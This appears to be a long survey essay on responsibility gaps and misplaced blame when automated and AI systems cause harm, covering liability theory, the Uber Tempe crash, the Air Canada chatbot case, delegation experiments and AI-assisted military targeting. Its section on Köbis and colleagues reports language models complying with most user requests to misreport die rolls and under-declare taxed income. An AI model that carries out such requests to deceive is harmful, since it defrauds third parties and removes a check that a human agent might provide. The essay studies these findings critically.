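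Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a principle for deciding who should be held responsible. At every stage of an AI system's life, people make deliberate choices about what it should optimise, which data to train it on, where to deploy it, what to ask it and whether to monitor the results. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a die, who chooses how many sides it has but not how it lands. He argues that people can be liable for a harm nobody intended if their choices made that kind of harm foreseeable, and that their responsibility increases the more specifically they intended the output.

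Product liability applies to the people who designed an AI system. Agency law, which includes the rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work, applies to the company that deploys the system, but Hilbert acknowledges that it may not cover the developer who trained it. American courts are only beginning to test these theories. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies after a teenager's suicide, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", which allowed the claim to proceed without settling who was liable.

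Hilbert lists four remaining problems. Courts may struggle to divide liability among many contributors, victims may be unable to prove fault inside an opaque model, some harms emerge only after deployment, and lawsuits take years. He would like a specialised regulator to help deal with these problems, a technology-specific intervention of the kind Dickinson distrusts.

Matthias and Sparrow could accept nearly all of this and still believe in the gap, because showing that someone can be made to pay does not show that anyone deserves blame. In Hilbert's own example, the American vaccine compensation fund, about 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury, let alone that its maker did anything wrong.

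Hilbert's chain of deliberate choices doesn't settle the question either, because all of those choices may have been good ones. The law might require the designers of Matthias's biopsy system to compensate a healthy patient for a false alarm, but if they were right to prefer false alarms to missed cancers, it would be odd to say they had wronged her.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that some of these gaps are worth having. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one whatever she does. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to decide which patients would get ventilators. Danaher doubts that a doctor can remove the conflict by reasoning that she should save whoever has the most years of healthy life ahead, and that she therefore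 did nothing wrong by letting the other patient die, because the dead patient's claim on her still feels real.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. If they hand it to another person, that person usually suffers instead. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks we get this benefit only if we accept that nobody is responsible for some of the machine's choices. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he warns that some systems may make tragic choices more burdensome.

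The main objection is that relieving people of responsibility also makes it easier to shirk. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department research centre, warns that military leaders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and formal checks can make them feel that the system authorised a killing and that they need not take responsibility for it. The discomfort that Danaher wants to reduce may be part of why people hesitate before killing.

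Delegation may not remove the tragic choice. If a hospital uses a program to allocate ventilators, someone must decide beforehand whether the program should consider a patient's age. That person makes the choice for hundreds of patients at once, probably without meeting any of them. This gives the doctor on the ward some relief, and it leaves no gap in responsibility as long as the person who set the rule has to answer for it. If nobody does, a dead patient's family has no one who can explain why the ventilator went to someone else.

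## The view that blame falls on the wrong people

Some writers think that when automated systems cause harm, responsibility usually shifts instead of disappearing. The people who made the important choices escape blame, and it falls on the machine or on the operator who happened to be nearest when something went wrong.

### Down to the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can take the blame for automated systems over which they had little control. She calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the force. In Elish's version, the person is harmed and the technology is protected.

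One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

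The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had not included a gauge that the operators needed.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to fly the plane themselves. The two junior pilots had mostly monitored automated planes. One of them raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed the crew's responses among several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the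 pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks this is more than scapegoating, because the rules can direct blame at the pilot without anyone intending it. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for a flight. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They certify the software by itself, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

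This doesn't happen after every accident. The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiation machine escaped most of the blame for its overdoses. They could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after highly publicised accidents.

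### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not work out where she was going. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

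Uber had also removed or weakened several protections:

- It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.
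- It made its software hold off braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and gave the driver no alert when that second began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision altogether.
- About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.
- It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones.

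Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

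The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. By law it does not assign fault, and its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported. But a reader who sees only the probable cause will think mainly of the driver.

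Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case against the company to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a short letter that gave no reasons. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

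Vasquez fits Elish's definition only partly, because she had considerable control. She could have braked at any time, her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and company policy banned phones. In her defence, people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and the NTSB regards long spells of distraction as a typical result. But this excuse is weaker because her attention didn't merely drift; she looked away from the road for as long as 26.5 seconds.

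It was therefore reasonable to blame her, but harder to defend blaming only her. Uber had caught other drivers using phones and still relied on one person whom it rarely checked. Polk may have been right that Uber's conduct was not a crime, since a poor safety culture does not by itself make a company criminally liable. But without Polk's reasons, the public cannot tell whether Uber avoided charges because of the law or because of the evidence.

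### Out to the machine

A 1986 New York Times headline that Elish cites attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", although people had written the software and others had decided it was safe to sell. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, calls this kind of thinking moral outsourcing. People treat an AI system as if it had made its own choices and overlook the choices of those who built or deployed it. Unlike a responsibility gap, moral outsourcing hides someone who may well deserve the blame.

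Air Canada tried something similar in a small-claims case in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

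Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the tribunal, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

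The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. The airline's own argument was broader and stranger, because it would also have excused the company for anything its human staff told customers.

The case is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low 2024), an exchange of emails, the lawyer Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide how much care a company owes when it cannot predict what its chatbot will write. That situation is the one that worries believers in the responsibility gap.

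### Complaints that reach nobody

Decision-makers can also escape blame without anyone else receiving it. The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sinks" for the arrangements that allow this. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he explains that a sink "has to break a link", so that feedback from the people a decision affects can no longer change how the system operates.

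The same essay gives the example of a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to complain to the executive. An insurer could build a similar sink by using a program to refuse claims while the staff who answer the phone can neither see the reasons for a refusal nor overrule it.

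In an accountability sink, unlike a responsibility gap, someone is to blame but the complaint cannot reach them. The hotel executive controlled the number of cleaners and could easily have foreseen that some rooms would not be ready. The two are easy to confuse. In *Accountability sinks*, 250bpm describes a couple who alternate weeks washing the dishes. One falls ill during their week, the dishes pile up, and the other does not feel responsible because it is not their turn. 250bpm concludes that nobody is to blame, but the healthy partner could have washed the dishes.

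### Telling misplaced blame from a gap

Evidence that an operator had little control shows only that she is the wrong person to blame, and perhaps nobody is to blame. Elish describes operators as absorbing responsibility when gaps in accountability arise, so a moral crumple zone and a responsibility gap can occur in the same accident. To show that responsibility has moved from someone else to the operator, it is also necessary to identify a person or organisation that had more control, knew or should have known about the danger, and escaped blame.

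That evidence exists for the Tempe crash. Afterward, Uber switched Volvo's braking back on, removed the one-second delay, put a second person in each car and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away. When Uber simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg. These changes show that better protection was possible, although hindsight can make a precaution look more obvious than it was. Uber's records of drivers using phones are better evidence, because the company had them before Herzberg died.

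In a true responsibility gap, a search of this kind would find only careful decisions, as it might for Matthias's cancer-detection system. Sometimes outsiders can't complete the search because the records are secret or disputed. This is a particular problem in war, as the argument over what caused the strike on Minab in Iran illustrates. Someone who declares a gap after an incomplete search may only lack the evidence to show who was at fault.

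Blaming the operator is correct if she had the information, time, authority and training to prevent the harm but failed to through carelessness or malice. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information. The Air France pilots are a harder case. Elish thinks they had enough information to recover but were badly placed to use it. Vasquez had what she needed to prevent the harm until she looked away from the road. Blaming her does not reduce the blame Uber deserves, just as blaming one of the mayor's two assassins does not excuse the other.

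This evidence does not show how often blame falls on the wrong people. Elish chose accidents that illustrate a pattern, and they were unusually well investigated, which makes it easier to identify others who were at fault but overlooked. Experiments can measure whom people tend to blame, but they cannot establish who deserved blame in accidents like these.

### Why the remedies differ

If nobody is at fault, victims need compensation through strict liability or a public fund, or society can refuse to use the system at all, as Sparrow recommends for autonomous weapons. If blame has fallen on the wrong people, then to find who is responsible, investigators need access to company records and a mandate to look beyond the operator, and customers need to be able to reach someone with the power to change a decision. Elish also suggests rethinking certification so that it covers how people and machines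 work together.

Compensation alone does little to correct misplaced blame. The criminal case still focused on the driver despite Uber's reported settlement, and Nissenbaum's worry that people stop looking once somebody has paid applies here. But if a harm was nobody's fault, pressure to name a culprit may produce another moral crumple zone.

People who fear a responsibility gap often propose requiring a human to approve the machine's recommendations. If that person cannot understand a recommendation or has no time to check it, the rule exposes them to blame without giving them real control. In the imagined air strike, the analyst who spent a minute on the file would be the obvious person to blame, while the official who chose the threshold months earlier would probably attract much less attention.

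## Whether delegating to AI changes how people act and whom they blame

Most people cheat less than they could get away with, partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Delegation might weaken this restraint if it lets someone profit from a lie without telling it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in 13 experiments with paid American volunteers.

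### Cheating through a machine

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

The first study divided 597 participants at random into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently:

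- **Rules:** participants stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training data:** they picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **Goal:** they set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The figure was about 75 per cent with rules, about 50 per cent with training data, and about 15 per cent with the dial. In a second study, with 801 participants, people in the last three groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

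Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit each method requires people to be. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. This does not explain why honesty also fell in the group that wrote rules, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. People may find it easier to decide on a lie once, in advance, than to tell it repeatedly while looking at the die.

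The 15 per cent honesty figure for the dial may partly reflect random choices. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so participants who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. People who used the dial or the training data were also more likely to cheat fully than partially. The dial probably encourages cheating, although the drop in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent exaggerates how many people it led to cheat.

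These participants would have trouble claiming they didn't know what the program would do. Köbis and colleagues showed the training data to a separate group, and for each set the group's most common prediction of the program's behavior was correct. The participants could not know which rolls the program would misreport, but they could foresee that it would misreport some and that they would profit. Himmelreich attributes the same kind of control and knowledge to a commander who sends out an unreliable drone, so the result fits the view that people remain responsible. It also supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that people take less care when they have an excuse, even a bad one.

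### Requests that people refuse and models carry out

In a third study, 390 participants used ordinary language instead of dials or rules. They wrote instructions for a human agent and a machine agent, each of which would report die rolls on their behalf. Participants judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the share at 40 per cent. Neither measure clearly showed that participants asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human.

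Human agents, however, complied with requests to cheat far less often than language models did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 more people to act as agents and gave them a financial incentive to follow the instructions they received. About half still refused when asked to cheat fully. Among the language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The difference persisted when people received the instructions meant for machines and machines received those meant for people, so it did not come from the wording.

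The fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine agent to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and a human agent 85.0 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent raters saw no difference between the instructions for machines and those for humans. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating, which was less often than in the die task but more often than people did.

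Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders to the models' instructions. In the die task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual response but not that of the other three models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best for all four. A company can write such a ban only if it knows in advance what its customers will want to lie about.

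All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these compliance rates are weak evidence about current models. Whatever the current rates, using a model instead of a person also affects who can be blamed. A clerk asked to falsify a tax return can refuse, which stops the fraud, or agree and share the blame. A model may also refuse if its developer has trained it well enough, but when it complies, nobody takes the clerk's share of the blame. The person who asked for the fraud remains fully responsible, so there is no responsibility gap, but the organisation has lost someone who might have objected.

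### Sharing a choice with a computer

Earlier work suggests that a machine partner makes less difference than one might expect from these results. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in Jena, Germany, with 399 people, most of them students. Each decision-maker chose between a fair split, which gave everyone €10, and a selfish one, which gave the decision-maker €12 and a passive recipient €2. Some decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split took effect only if both partners chose it. The computer chose it as often as human partners had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

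Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone and most common among those with a human partner, with the computer group in between. Neither these differences nor the differences in guilt were statistically significant. But with only about 60 active decision-makers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome than people with a human partner, and about 16 points more than people with a computer partner. The difference of about two points between the two partner groups could have been chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel are referring to this difference between human and computer partners when they conclude that they found "no treatment effect on perceived responsibility or guilt".

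The computer therefore seems to have relieved people of responsibility about as much as another person would have. Kirchkamp and Strobel had predicted that it would relieve them less, because a computer cannot really bear responsibility. Yet any participant could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it, whatever their partner did.

Versions of the study also summarise it differently. A conference version with the same title (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the journal article (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sharing a decision with a machine has no effect, though it is better evidence that a predictable machine and a human partner have similar effects.

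That is compatible with the cheating experiments. In Jena the selfish option was explicit, so nobody could hide it behind a vague instruction. When Köbis and colleagues asked people to write instructions in ordinary language, it likewise made little difference whether the recipient was a person or a machine. The large effects appeared with the dial and the training data, which let participants ask for a result without describing how to get it. People can be vague with human subordinates too, as when a manager asks for better figures and doesn't want to know how the staff produced them. Köbis and colleagues did not test a human agent who received only a dial setting, so their results don't show how much of the effect depends on the agent being a machine.

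Other games have produced mixed results. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent involved it, and they gave away significantly less money than those who did not. Because participants made this choice themselves, some of the difference may be due to stingier people being more inclined to use ChatGPT.

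*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Selfish players in that game can also hurt themselves, unlike people who misreport a die roll. Delegation does not always make people behave worse, and the incentives and the form of the instructions seem to matter.

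### Blame when a person and a machine both fail

The clearest experimental support for the view that blame falls on the wrong people comes from hypothetical car crashes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other monitored the road and could intervene.

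When only one driver had made a mistake, such as when the car was safely on course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake because the first was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. Participants blamed the human more than the machine for these crashes in all five studies, although the size of the difference varied greatly.

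| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

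(In the first three studies, the figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility.)

Awad and colleagues emphasise that the result held in the representative sample, where 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more. But that sample also produced the smallest difference, at 2.6 points. They warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly if courts are left to set the safety standards for these cars. A difference that small would rarely decide a case by itself, so the warning depends mainly on the smaller studies.

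In the first study, a machine driving towards the pedestrian received 57 points when a human was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was, even though it behaved identically in both cases. A company could reduce the blame it receives by putting a person in the car, even if that person makes the car no safer. This resembles what happened after the crash in Tempe, one of the cases that prompted the research.

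Unequal blame is not necessarily unfair, because the human may have had a better chance to prevent the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examine a case closer to Elish's moral crumple zone in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They point out that people struggle to take over at once when the automation fails, so it is unreasonable to expect a driver to remain constantly ready.

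*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict these findings. In its two studies, people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Participants considered how difficult the situation was, but they blamed the automated vehicle more even in situations that might be harder for it than for a person.

The results probably differ because Franklin and colleagues compared an automated vehicle to a human driving a car, while Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same car. People may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone and more leniently when they can also blame a human. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, a fully automated car received 76 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 60 when a human supervised its driving.

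This explanation does not account for all the findings. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites two studies that compared equally severe crashes and got conflicting results. Participants in one held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver, while those in the other judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it.

The same paper describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If real operators expect a similar reaction, they have a reason to approve a strike they doubt, and the responsibility that is supposed to make them careful could make them less careful.

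Awad and colleagues leave open why people blame machines less in shared control. People may not see a machine as fully capable of moral choice. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI system's moral agency at 3.06 on average and a human driver's at 3.52. The ratings differed only when the decision was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the best overall outcome. When the decision followed a moral rule, participants rated the two about the same.

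### When the machine takes the blame

A machine can also draw blame away from a person. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, apply Elish's term to the machine instead of the operator. In their study, 113 students at an American university each exchanged messages with an anonymous partner. Each pair had to agree on a ranking of nine people, and the top five would get places in a lifeboat.

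The partner actually worked for the researchers and followed a script. The partner agreed with the student's choices in half the conversations and refused to reach any agreement in the other half. Some pairs used WhatsApp, while others used Google Allo, an app that suggested short AI-generated replies. The students then divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage.

After a failed conversation on WhatsApp, students assigned 83.5 per cent of the responsibility to their partner. With Allo, they assigned 64 per cent to the partner and part of the rest to the AI, while their own share hardly changed. They also trusted an uncooperative partner more if they had used Allo. After successful conversations, they gave the AI almost no credit.

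The AI did not deserve its share of the blame, because the partner never used its suggestions. The students could not know this, but they had little reason to think a suggested reply had prevented an agreement. This looks like a small, everyday case of moral outsourcing, although the students were excusing someone else rather than themselves.

The method may have inflated the effect. Only students who used Allo could assign a share of responsibility to the AI, and some may have done so because the form offered that option. Students assigned the AI almost no responsibility after successful conversations, which partly counters this concern, but people look harder for causes when something has gone wrong. The two groups also used different apps, and after exclusions only 24 students remained in each of the groups whose conversations failed.

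Blame therefore moved in different directions in these experiments. In the crash stories, outsiders judged a death and mostly blamed the person who should have been watching. In the lifeboat task, people judged a partner they had just been chatting with and found it convenient to blame the software. Similarly, a newspaper's readers might blame an editor for a false article while her staff readily blame the AI.

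### Handing over a decision and following advice

Several of these experiments suggest that people do not like leaving decisions to machines, despite automation bias. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe a study by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision affecting someone else, either to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved in an earlier game. About 27 per cent chose the algorithm. Impartial observers also gave larger rewards to participants who had delegated to a person, regardless of the outcome. In the third and fourth studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants said afterwards that they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

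But someone who dislikes handing over a decision may still follow a machine's recommendation. An analyst who approves a target formally keeps the decision, and she can see it as her own even if she always accepts what the software proposes. Other people may criticise her for openly delegating to an algorithm, whereas following its advice can look like diligence. These experiments tested delegation, so they are not evidence that an approving officer will resist bad advice. According to earlier research cited by Hohenstein and Jung, people tend to believe a computer's judgement is superior until it makes a mistake.

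People may also follow advice they do not fully believe. Awad and colleagues mention the suspicion that some American judges rely too heavily on risk scores because the scores reduce their responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who releases someone with a low score can point to the score, but she has to defend the decision by herself if the score was high.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people overrate the machine, showing them its errors might help. If they want protection from blame, they may already know about the errors, and asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement would be more useful. We can't tell which explanation is right from how long a reviewer spends on each case, which is disputed for Israeli targeting in Gaza, because a person might approve quickly for either reason.

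### From volunteers to soldiers and editors

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Someone who cheated on every die roll gained 25 cents, and nobody lost a job or went to prison. Köbis and colleagues partly address this limitation by noting that behaviour in the die task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. It is therefore reasonable to apply their findings to routine dishonesty at work, but applying them to decisions to kill is much harder to justify.

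Findings from civilian volunteers may not apply to soldiers, who train for their decisions, act under orders and can expect punishment for disobedience. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* notes that earlier experiments on obeying orders used civilian volunteers, who may have more autonomy than military personnel. In the die task, half the human agents refused to cheat and lost a little money as a result. A soldier who refuses an order may lose much more, but he may also have a legal duty to refuse. The refusal rate among soldiers could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among online volunteers.

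The die task also involved a different kind of wrong from the one likely in military targeting. Participants knew the true number and chose whether to report it. An analyst looking at a possible target usually does not know who is inside the building, and her likely failing is to check too little. An experiment about lying for money cannot measure how carefully people check. The drone story is closer to military targeting, but it asked people to judge someone else's decision.

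The results on cheating apply better to publishers. An editor who instructs an AI agent to attract as many readers as possible resembles a participant who turns the dial towards profit. She has not asked for falsehoods, and she may prefer not to think about how the agent will follow her instruction. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which the authorities took action against a tool meant to help consumers write reviews that had produced specific false claims from vague guidance. But unlike an anonymous participant, a publisher has a reputation to protect and may have to pay damages, so it has reason to be careful.

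Awad and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation of the findings about blame. The studies used short neutral descriptions, but the public learns about real crashes from emotional reports, opinion pieces and community leaders. Jurors also hear evidence from both sides. That evidence could correct the tendency to blame the human or strengthen it, probably depending on what it shows about the company.

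Köbis and colleagues expect dishonesty to increase because delegation will become cheaper and more frequent, even if machines never make anyone more willing to cheat. They add that a machine may leave more evidence than a human agent. A manager can hint to an employee at what he wants and later deny it, but an instruction to an AI agent may remain in a log. In the case of the false article about the doctor, a log could show whether the editor had asked the agents to check names against the court record or only to publish quickly.

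## Whether the person who approves an AI-generated target makes the decision

An officer who approves a target formally decides to strike it, even if software suggested it. Whether her decision is more than a formality depends on whether she would have rejected a bad suggestion. Suppose the analyst in the imagined air strike would have approved the shopkeeper's house as readily as a militia commander's. Her approval then made no difference to which of them died. She hardly chose the house, though she may still deserve blame for not checking it.

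Nobody can tell from a single approval whether the approver made the decision, because that depends on what would have happened with a different target. The evidence from recent wars is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from anonymous officials.

### From data to strike

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows an openly fictional attack through six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identification, selecting a target, striking it and assessing the result. (A "kill chain" is the series of steps between finding a target and destroying it.)

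In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual changes and flag twelve sites in a month. Unmarked trucks have been visiting one of them, a disused community centre, so the army tracks every phone that enters. One phone sends a text message, and a software translation of it includes the words "launching soon", which sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the translator is unavailable, so she relies on the software's translation.

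The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. It has already scored residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, using their phone calls, social media and movements past hacked security cameras. Christo scores 7, and the system classifies anyone with 7 or more as a member. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. She looks at only some of it before confirming the score. Her commanders quickly sign off and send a drone, whose software labels four figures loading crates as men of military age. The analyst then urges a strike before the trucks leave.

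People make judgements here about the translation, the score, the drone and the strike, but each time they are mostly judging what software produced at an earlier stage. As in the imagined air strike, the commanders see less than the analyst does, and whoever set the threshold may have had more influence than any of them.

Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so almost everything in it goes wrong. Airwars says the technology is real and that advanced militaries use it in places including Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. But real analysts may have more time than in the story, or may have a translator.

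Software also affects which targets a person considers. Internal documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe a program on Israeli Hermes drones that classifies targets and determines whether to pass the information to command centres, air force personnel or troops on the ground. An officer who can reject the targets on her screen therefore has no chance to review those the program didn't send.

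*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was directed at the compound, Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone video and other surveillance, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

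The commander made that decision in the ordinary sense. He could have held fire and, as far as is publicly known, Maven had not identified the people in the vehicle as enemies. Without the software, though, he would probably not have had a vehicle to decide about. His responsibility depends on what else he knew, which the Pentagon has not published. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the programme.

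### Gaza and the 20-second check

The Israeli military has used at least two AI-based tools in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender lists people. A human analyst reviews the Gospel's recommendations and may pass them on. After someone accepts a target, another program, Fire Factory, assigns aircraft and munitions and proposes a schedule, cutting hours of work to minutes.

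Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the Gospel could produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, whereas human analysts had produced about 50 a year. In early November 2023, the military said the division using the Gospel had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war. By mid-December it said it had struck more than 22,000 targets, but the American broadcaster NPR could not establish how many came from the Gospel.

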